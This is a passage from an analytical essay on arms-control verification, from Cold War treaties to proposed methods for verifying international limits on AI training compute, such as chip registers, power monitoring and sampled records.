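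The 1972 ban on biological weapons also weakened the case for accepting inspectors later. A government that refused inspections in the test-ban talks risked losing the treaty, but after 1972 a government could refuse them and still keep the biological weapons ban. Countries that cared more about trade could therefore demand concessions on export controls in return for accepting inspectors.

Waiting for verification would probably have been worse than signing the convention without it. The chemical weapons ban took two decades longer, although chemical plants are easier to identify and inspect than biological ones. If governments had insisted on the same standard for biological weapons, they might still have no ban. The Soviet Union could then have built its arsenal legally, and other countries would have had less reason not to compete. The more avoidable mistake was to leave the convention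 without even a way to investigate a suspicious outbreak if the accused government tried to veto the investigation.

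## How verification and political will affect each other

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, while under the INF Treaty Americans watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant around the clock. Biological work is harder to inspect than missiles, but the governments behind the two treaties also had different aims. Political scientists disagree about how often technical difficulty prevents an agreement and how often governments use it as an excuse. Their theories help in judging when experts should study verification.

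### The case for studying first

An early study can show whether an acceptable agreement is possible. Two governments may both want a limit but find that the necessary inspections would expose too much sensitive information, and it is better to learn this before their leaders have promised a treaty. Early work also shortens the wait between an agreement and working inspections, and gives experts from rival countries time to learn to trust each other's methods.

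The historical cases most strongly support the argument about time. The Group of Scientific Experts had much of a seismic network running before negotiators finished the 1996 test ban treaty, but the inspectors at Votkinsk waited 21 months for CargoScan. Trust among experts is less dependable. The heads of all three delegations to Technical Working Group 2 had worked together in Geneva the year before, yet in December 1959 their teams divided largely by nationality.

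It is harder for a study to show whether an agreement is possible, because that depends on both what inspectors would detect and what else they might learn.

### A bargain over access

Two rivals could both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors with enough access to verify compliance would also learn things that are useful in a war. The usual explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view, because a government could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

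An agreement therefore has to give inspectors enough access that cheating is not worth the risk, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting what they learn than by keeping the agreement.

Suppose country B promises not to build a certain missile and country A checks. B would gain 30 units of advantage if it built the missile in secret, and would lose 45 if A caught it. If A's chance of catching B is p, B can't expect to gain by cheating when 45p is at least 30(1 − p), so p must be at least 40 per cent. A gains 10 units from the agreement, so it will keep to it unless it could gain more than 10 by using what its inspectors have seen.

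| Access that B allows | A's chance of catching B | A's gain from exploiting B's secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (A uses satellites) | 20% | 0 | B cheats |
| Declared factories | 50% | 6 | Both keep the agreement |
| Any site at any time | 90% | 15 | A exploits the secrets |

The numbers are illustrative, and Coe and Vaynman's model has many rounds and allows for a secret programme that fails. But the example shows how a bargain can become impossible. If the missile were worth 180 units to B instead of 30, A would need an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A could get that only with access to every site, which B could not safely allow.

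A government may oppose inspection to hide a weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed international inspection partly because it would reveal how far British stocks of war material had fallen. British ministers feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

To find out whether a bargain is possible, experts would need to know both the chance of detection and the value of the host government's secrets. They can estimate the chance of detection, as the scientists did in 1958, but only the host government knows what its secrets are worth, and it has reason to exaggerate.

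Outsiders badly misjudged Iraq's motives after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had ended, the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons. That office also protected him from assassination, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Most American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman claim that the United States would not have invaded in 2003 if inspections had posed no danger to the regime. That is less certain, because Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

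### When better instruments help

A technical advance can make an agreement possible by improving detection from outside. In the example, satellites good enough to give A a 45 per cent chance of catching B would remove the need for inspectors. American and Soviet talks on a freeze of long-range missiles failed in 1964, but Coe and Vaynman think better satellites later made the first strategic arms limitation agreement (SALT I) possible. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no such advance, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it.

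An instrument can also reduce what inspectors learn. At Votkinsk, a sensor showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one, which made it safer to admit foreign inspectors. In the table, this would be like cutting the exposure for visits to any site from 15 units to eight.

However, some improvements make verification both more effective and more intrusive. According to War on the Rocks, better analysis of monitoring data uncovers more violations but also reveals more about permitted activities. A government must also consider what a rival could infer from the same records using the tools available ten years later.

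Chayes (2006) notes that detecting small weapons takes close-range methods such as environmental sampling, and that a distance of even 20 kilometres may defeat verification. More sensitive sampling equipment is therefore little use if the host country doesn't let inspectors get close enough to use it.

Even national technical means, such as satellites and listening stations, depend partly on what the other government is willing to tolerate. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of a 1985 book from the Stockholm peace research institute, compares two American methods of watching Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to photographic satellites in 1963, probably because it expected to benefit from its own. American stations also intercepted the radio signals that missiles transmitted during test flights. These signals helped analysts measure a missile's carrying capacity,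 which the SALT II treaty later limited, and its accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. From the mid-1970s Soviet engineers encrypted more and more of the signals. Encrypting a signal takes much less effort than hiding a missile base from a satellite.

### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

How much access inspectors need, and how much they learn from it, depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) assess 24 weapon technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, judged by the technology's physical features, how countries develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

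Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and when integration is high they will see many things unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few other uses | Used widely in the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible with limited access |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: intensive inspection needed, but governments can accept it | Drones, cyber weapons, weapons in space: almost no agreements |

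Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that governments can still ban a technology in this zone if they give up on verifying the ban.

They can also change what the limit covers. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers between the wars could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have removed the need to tell army lorries from civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easy to monitor but extremely expensive.

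Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology decides the outcome. One of their examples shows how hard it is to isolate technology's effect. They attribute the failure of cold war talks on anti-satellite weapons to insurmountable problems of detection and disclosure. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, another chapter of the 1985 book, reports that some analysts had made a strong case that such a ban would be highly verifiable. It also cites an analysis finding that many officials who called the ban unverifiable opposed any such pact. If this is right, the talks would probably have failed even if satellites and weapons had looked completely different from each other.

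### The case for committing first

Those who want governments to commit first argue that experts cannot design inspections until they know what is banned. They add that governments open their factories only when they want an agreement, and that the required standard of detection changes with political interest.

Experts need a defined violation to look for, but they can assume a limit, as Melman's contributors did, without waiting for a real one.

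The argument about access is stronger. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal, at least in principle, before anyone can usefully consider how to enforce it. The INF negotiations fit this view. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders decided in the mid-1980s that their generals resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. The factories held much the same secrets as before, but the leaders now thought that exposing them would do less harm. An expert who had estimated that harm from Soviet behaviour in 1980 would have greatly overestimated it.

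Governments have also accepted limits before working out the inspections. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that the Senate approved the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before there were agreements on how to inspect its members.

But a commitment can be too vague to help. During the test-ban talks, the Soviet negotiator Tsarapkin compared the Western approach to arguing about how to preserve a bearskin when the bear was still in the woods, because the West wanted to settle verification before agreeing to a ban. SIPRI sees some sense in this, because countries that have already agreed to a ban share an interest in preserving it. An American could reply that countries should find out whether a ban can be verified before agreeing to one.

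In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union tried the Soviet approach of making a political commitment before working out verification, and signed a joint statement of principles for general and complete disarmament. The American representative, John McCloy, immediately insisted that inspectors should check the weapons each country kept as well as those it destroyed. The Soviet representative, Valerian Zorin, refused. The two governments had not agreed even on what inspectors would count, so experts had little to work with.

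The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that the US government is reluctant to confront violators once it has a treaty to protect, and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, committing first may make a government less willing to act on violations its monitors find.

Political interest can also appear suddenly. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's latest book argues that domestic upheavals such as a change of leader can make arms control possible. This is a reason to study verification early, because experts who wait for a political commitment may not be ready when one comes.

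### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American policy gives the clearest evidence that the standard of detection changes with politics. Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, verification was "adequate" if the United States would detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, argued that this left no good way to cheat, because any violation large enough to matter would be visible.

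SIPRI describes three American schools of thought on verification. Brown's approach, which it calls substantive, is concerned with military effects. People in the legalistic school thought every violation mattered, because tolerating small ones would encourage larger ones. The school SIPRI calls metaphysical relied on the saying "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This is true by definition, and would be equally true of any other country. No inspection can satisfy a government that reasons this way, because finding nothing only suggests to it that the other side is good at hiding.

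The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, wanted provisions that would also reduce the number of ambiguous situations. SIPRI calls the new word little more than symbolic, because officials still had to decide how much ambiguity they could tolerate. This seems too dismissive, since ambiguous evidence can damage an agreement even when nobody has cheated. The exchange *Wellen and Ford* gives the conservative case for strictness: governments mainly need treaties with countries whose intentions they distrust, so they must be very sure that those countries will comply.

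Scientists cannot settle the standard for adequate verification by calculating a probability. A 30 per cent chance of detection might deter a cautious cheat, but a nervous government might want 90 per cent. SIPRI gives the example of a proposed halt to producing nuclear material for weapons. Supporters of the halt considered monitoring adequate if it could detect secret production equal to 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. Production at that rate, one per cent a year, would have been enough for at least 1,000 bombs. Brown thought that if a president accepted such a figure, it would probably appear on the front page of the New York Times.

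In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, suggested as a general rule that countries with thousands of weapons could tolerate some uncertainty but would need more inspection as they disarmed. Ten hidden bombs matter more against an arsenal of 50, he reasoned, than against one of 5,000. Demands for verification should then have relaxed as arsenals grew over the next two decades, but they became stricter. SIPRI concludes that Wiesner was wrong to assume a constant level of distrust, and that suspicion tends to rise with the number of weapons.

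Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that deciding how to evaluate compliance is a political problem in its own right. In her account, governments agree on verification when the important people at home and abroad want the treaty and think workable verification will not be too burdensome, while opponents use the real difficulties of verification to block the treaty. In her later book, *The Politics of Verification*, which follows the test-ban debate from Eisenhower to Clinton, she concludes that the end of the Cold War did not settle how much verification is appropriate, and that coalitions and compromises would continue to shape the answer.

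Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is an obstacle only because inspection exposes secrets. If inspection were harmless, each government could allow enough of it to satisfy the other side's sceptics. In their model, the two sides always reach a deal when monitoring does not affect military strength.

The test ban is hard to reconcile with this prediction, because governments agreed on a text only decades after seismologists had met the American demands of 1963. Coe and Vaynman could answer that American officials never thought the monitoring was good enough, but Gallagher notes that the Reagan administration announced that a complete ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. Her account fits this evidence better. Coe and Vaynman explain well why governments that want a limit may still fail to agree, but they assume that both sides would gain from one.

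### Verification as a way to refuse

A government that opposes a limit can ask for more research, or it can demand inspections that the other side will reject. When the SALT I talks began, Nixon told his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, to require on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Smith wrote that Nixon must have known Moscow was unlikely to accept. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the American aircraft maker Lockheed would want Soviet colonels in its secret workshops either.

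The Stimson Center says that debates over verification are usually a surrogate for larger political issues. But a technical objection can still be honest, and a government's motives are often mixed. One way to judge an objection is to see what the government does once its demand is met. In the INF talks, the United States retreated from its demand once Moscow accepted it. But in the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, it ratified the treaty once it had the measurements it wanted.

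In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) see that dispute as showing how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends. But they also credit the talks with new verification procedures, useful precedents and a change in attitudes about Soviet compliance. Governments could use the results of this research even though it began partly as a means of delay.

A verification study can serve as an excuse for delay for a while, but once experts have shown how to detect a violation, opponents of the treaty have to find another objection or admit that they do not want the limit.

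### Scoring 31 treaties

In April 2026, Wan, Miars and colleagues tested in *Trust but Quantify* whether the most dangerous weapons have the strictest verification rules, using 31 agreements from the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 based on six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each had a weight of 2.0. Automatic inspections, which a host cannot delay or refuse, and coverage of the different phases of a weapon's life each had a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and provisions for national technical means had lower weights.

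| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
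| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, so danger seems to make some difference. But there were many exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which scored low. Wan and colleagues conclude that the political conditions of the negotiations explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had the same reasons and the same ability to demand strict rules from each other.

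This explanation is plausible for the American and Soviet treaties, but the scores do not establish it. None of the six features measures political conditions, so the explanation is the researchers' interpretation. It also fits the Iran deal poorly, since that deal has the fourth-highest score although it limited only Iran's programme. Vaynman and Volpe's theory offers another explanation for part of the pattern. Missiles are easy to distinguish and have few civilian uses, while biological technology is hard to distinguish and has many.

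The scores also measure the rules written into a treaty, not the chance of catching a violator. The interwar naval treaties had no inspectors and would earn very few points, although spies could count battleships fairly reliably. Because the database contains only agreements that governments reached, it cannot show how often disputes over verification prevented one.

The exercise came out of a two-day research event, and the researchers chose the weights, so the decimal places mean little. They also made a tool that lets readers change the weights. The scores are useful for comparing what treaties provide for, and they show that danger alone does not determine how strict the rules are. To test the political explanation, researchers would have to rate the political conditions of each negotiation without knowing its score, and include negotiations that failed.

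### Working in rounds

SIPRI concludes that governments can decide how much verification is enough only by negotiating specific agreements. This is the main argument for doing technical and political work together. Each political decision narrows the question experts have to answer, and negotiators learn from the answer what to bargain over next. For example, because Gorbachev accepted a total ban on intermediate-range missiles, experts could turn from counting a permitted force to telling two similar missiles apart at Votkinsk.

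Negotiators can use the same method to explore the range in the worked example. Country B might offer access to its factories but not its barracks, and experts could then estimate how much excluding the barracks lowers the chance of detection. If it falls from 50 to 35 per cent, Country A knows it must ask for something else, such as more visits to the factories. Neither government has to reveal what all its secrets are worth, because B's offers and refusals show which ones it most wants to protect.

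This approach has three weaknesses. A new finding can upset negotiations already under way, as the American seismic data did in January 1959. Experts who report to negotiators are under pressure to defend their government's position. The approach also requires a negotiation, so it offers no guidance on what experts should do in the years before one starts.

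## What can be learned about verifying AI training compute before an agreement

No government has accepted a limit on training compute, so experts who study how to verify one have to assume its terms. They can then calculate how many chips a violation would take, build instruments, and measure how often those instruments fail.

Developers train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting it slightly after each step, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Inference is the use of the finished model. The same chips can do both, so an inspector who finds a building full of AI chips doesn't know whether anyone is training a model there.

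Compute is easier to monitor than a developer's other main needs, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that chips are physical objects, so states can count and control them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. A large training run needs many thousands of these chips and enough power to run them. By Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, compute is still hard to limit, because military and civilian users throughout the economy run similar work on similar chips.

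### A reference rule of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose an agreement obliges governments to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A US executive order required developers to report runs of this size from October 2023 until January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

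Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 would manage this if it spent 60 per cent of its capacity waiting for data or for other chips. The threshold then takes:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

| Chips working together | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 128 | 62 years |
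| 5,000 | 19 months |
| 25,000 | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

Chips that are twice as fast would halve these times. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips draw 100 megawatts for a month. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would draw only five megawatts, which is much easier to conceal, but the operator would have to keep it hidden for a year and a half.

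Inspectors can rule out a single undeclared run above the threshold without knowing what every chip did in every hour. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and inspectors need evidence that all but 69 million of them, or about 92 per cent, were used for something else. Researchers call this method compute accounting. It gets harder as the number of chips grows. In a country with a million chips, 69 million hours are 0.8 per cent of the annual total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent. The detection threshold, in the sense seismologists used for a test ban, therefore depends on how many chips a country has as well as on the instruments.

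### Checking a sample of the records

Inspectors can check a random sample of chip-hours, since nobody can recheck hundreds of millions of them. Suppose the operator keeps one record for each chip-hour. If a fraction p of the records would reveal a violation, n random checks will find at least one such record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 per cent and inspectors check 300 records, the chance that they miss every bad record is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The total number of records makes almost no difference as long as it is large. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that 3,200 checks would detect false reporting in 0.1 per cent of records with 96 per cent probability.

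The formula can be combined with the reference rule. Suppose an operator uses declared chips for one secret run of 10^26 FLOP during a year and enters false records for those hours:

| Declared chips | Share of the year's records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.9% | 37 |
| 1 million | 0.79% | About 380 |
| 10 million | 0.079% | About 3,800 |

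These are small numbers for a treaty between major powers, but they depend on assumptions that a cheating party would try to violate. Undeclared chips have no records, so sampling records will not find them. A check may also fail to expose a false record. If checks miss half of the false records they examine, 300 checks give a 78 per cent chance of detection instead of 95.

The checks must also be independent. Suppose a country has 100 data centres of equal size and all the false records come from one of them. If inspectors choose three data centres at random and check 100 records at each, they make 300 checks but have only a 3 per cent chance of visiting the one with the false records.

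Inspectors could also miss a large run that is split between sites. If ten data centres each contribute 10^25 FLOP to the same model, every record may be truthful and every site may stay below the threshold, so inspectors would have to notice that the ten jobs belong together. Scher and Thiergart warn that improvements in distributed training could let clusters of about 5,000 chips carry out a large run jointly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of monitoring methods, adds that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when developers spread the work across providers.

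### Three estimates of how long it would take

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates what verification would require, as do studies by Scher and Thiergart and by Harack and colleagues. All three sort the methods in similar ways. Some methods depend on security features inside the chips, some on separate devices such as power meters and network taps, and some on people.

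| Means | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | At least two years for secure new chips, and more than another year to replace most existing ones | Severe, unsolved security problems; may mean replacing millions of chips | Several years before new chips are a meaningful share of the total |
| Devices outside the chip | One to two years to develop a sealed unit beside the chip, and about a year to produce and fit it | Could be fitted to existing chips, but evadable until research advances | Perhaps only several months for some narrow-purpose devices |
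| Whistleblowers and interviews | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent | Need little preparation; effectiveness unclear | Quick to set up, but too unreliable to be the main safeguard |

Scher and Thiergart think that verifying many agreements is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, though verifiable after five years of serious effort. These verdicts differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and argue that physical inspection can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the computers under inspection, so verification has to work without exposing their secrets. Scher and Thiergart's estimate would be more realistic if a government opened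 its data centres, but engineers cannot predict whether it will.

None of these lead times comes from building the system in question. The three studies are also not fully independent, because Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, both contributed to the report by Harack and colleagues. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, but their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed. The estimates are useful for deciding what to start early, but they deserve caution as predictions, given how late CargoScan was.

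### Locating the chips

Inspectors could start with a register of chips and their owners. They would visit declared data centres, count the chips, check their identifying numbers against the register and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible today. It would be a large job, because millions of chips are already in use and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips would be easier to track, starting at the few factories that make them.

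The alternative is for chips to report their own location. A server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The method gives only a rough position, which may suit governments that do not want foreigners to know exactly where their chips are. But if someone extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-equipped state, and expect a dependable system to take two to four years.

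American politicians and companies are already arguing about whether such tracking is feasible, though for enforcing export controls rather than a treaty. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes the chipmaker Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The account is second-hand, and both sides have an interest in the answer. Engineers could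 settle much of the dispute with a trial in which they place a few hundred chips in known locations, let a hostile team try to disguise some of them, and count the errors.

Congress may not require such technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version of the Chip Security Act that does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes text that counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an operator could move chips before an expected visit, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. Congressional leaders later approved adding the bill to the annual defence legislation, but final passage is still to come, according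 to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

Neither counting nor signals will find chips that were never registered. American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Assuming a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, a billion dollars buys 25,000 chips, which together would pass 10^26 FLOP in less than four months.

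Scher and Thiergart do not expect searches for secret data centres to fill this gap reliably. Satellite images can show large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but usually not whether the computers inside are for AI. Searching might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Smaller sites could still be used to break the reference rule within a year, so the register would have to be nearly complete from the start.

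### Checking declared data centres

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out whether the chips are training a model. Researchers made the most progress on this in 2026. Training repeats a cycle of calculating and updating the model, which creates a pattern in the chip's power draw that usually differs from the pattern for inference.

Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors already inside nine types of Nvidia chip, which record power, temperature and memory use once a second. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They then designed 20 families of techniques for disguising training and tested the software on each family without first showing it examples from that family. Detection fell to 43 per cent for the hardest one. A more basic weakness is that the operator controls the computer that passes on the readings and could replace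 them with false ones, so the method needs tamper-proof hardware that does not yet exist in a form rival states would trust.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cables. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and their software identified training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Against three of four disguises that the software had not seen, it caught training at least 99 per cent of the time. Against the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, until they added a rule for recognising when a model is being updated, which raised detection to at least 98 per cent. They designed the rule after seeing how that disguise worked, so it may do less well against a new one.

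In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded what the declared work looked like and flagged anything that differed from it, instead of teaching software to recognise training. Scher and Thiergart had suggested this approach, in which inspectors would read the operator's code once while recording the chip's power use, and afterwards watch only the power use. Kimpson's monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second recordings of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 periods of training that he had hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds.

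The method depends on an honest baseline. When the baseline recordings left out a permitted activity, Kimpson's monitor raised constant alarms, which were at least a sign that something was wrong. When the baseline secretly included training, the monitor could miss hidden training and raise no alarms. Inspectors can guard against this by running known training to see whether the monitor flags it, but in one of Kimpson's tests the monitor passed that check and still missed hidden training. A treaty would therefore need rules on who controls the chips while inspectors record the baseline.

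A power meter at the entrance to a data centre would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied a meter that takes as few as two readings a second (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). In their simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but monitoring for a whole day still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP could be monitored for longer than that, because it lasts for weeks even on 100,000 chips.

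| Test | Set-up | Training detected without disguise | Against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors inside nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip, with a baseline of declared work | At least 99.9% | At least 99.9% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole data centre | At least 96% | At least 27% of five-minute recordings |

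The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different recordings, disguises and definitions of success. The largest test on real hardware used eight chips, and nobody has published a test on a working data centre with thousands. Kimpson used a small model and did not let an opponent adapt the disguises to his monitor. In the simulation, other equipment with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm.

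False alarms matter more at full scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if it were typical, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Because a large training run needs thousands of chips, inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and react only when thousands of chips raise them together. But that would also make it easier for a cheat to avoid detection by spreading the work thinly. Experts can measure this trade-off before anyone signs a treaty.

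Researchers can also measure how much extra time and compute it takes to hide training. The disguises tested by Gargiulo and Kulp slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In small-scale training by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that worked best against the building's meter required 93 to 267 per cent more compute for the same result. If this held for large models, a run that normally takes 29 days on 100,000 chips would take 56 to 106 days when disguised. A cheat would have to hide for longer and might lose its lead over an honest rival.

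Inspectors could also check a declared data centre physically. They could have the operator divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. A single group would need 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need verification soon, because inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing any code. But the slow connections would hamper permitted work with images and video, and a new training method that needed less communication could defeat the method.

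### Confirming a workload without exposing it

A power reading can suggest that a chip is training a model, but it cannot show which model, with what data, or whether a declared run stayed at its declared size. Inspectors could confirm these details by having part of the work repeated on other computers and comparing the results. This is difficult because the code and the finished model may be among the operator's most valuable secrets.

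Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. For each job, the operator would first give inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the code and data that can't be used to reconstruct them. If inspectors later chose to check that job, the operator would send the full data to the neutral centre. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitment, repeat some of the work and report only whether the job complied. The information barriers developed for nuclear warheads work on the same principle.

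Parts of this system exist. Some leading AI chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used this feature in a pilot project with the AI company Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The participants in that trial were cooperating, and a hostile state would try much harder to break the security. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of confidential computing and related technology in 2024.

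Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that is meant to work without any chip that both sides must trust. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and compute a cryptographic commitment for everything that passed through. Optical splitters would let the operator see what the inspectors received, so that the device could not secretly pass on the contents of the traffic. The device would also remove places in the traffic where someone could hide a message.

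The published work is a design, not a working machine. Its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A working device would make it harder to send a finished model out of the data centre unnoticed, provided that inspectors also stopped anyone from carrying it out on a disk, but it would not directly detect a secret training run inside. Checking records by repeating the work is also difficult, because AI calculations do not always give exactly the same answer twice, and inspectors would need to tell harmless differences from false records.

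Nobody has built the neutral data centre either, and governments would have to agree on its location, guards and hardware. Until it exists, inspectors could confirm a workload only by looking at the code themselves. Physical access can replace much of the technology when inspectors count chips or examine cables, but using it to check workloads would expose the information that the technology is supposed to protect.

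### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A large training run needs people as well as chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of specialists have the skills to contribute to advanced AI development or chip production. Any of them might report a violation, and inspectors could interview them. Baker and colleagues consider such reports and interviews the most readily available verification methods, since they need no new technology.

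The effectiveness of whistleblowers is much harder to estimate than that of a power meter. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99 per cent, but if 50 know, it is only 39 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the independence is doubtful. A government would pick loyal staff and watch them, and workers who saw a colleague punished would be less likely to speak. Experts cannot run a realistic trial of whistleblowing in a laboratory.

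The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines and protect them from dismissal, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If it becomes law, officials will learn how many useful reports a reward attracts. But the law would protect people from their employers, and someone who exposes a secret government project needs protection from the government. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but not until long after biological weapons were banned.

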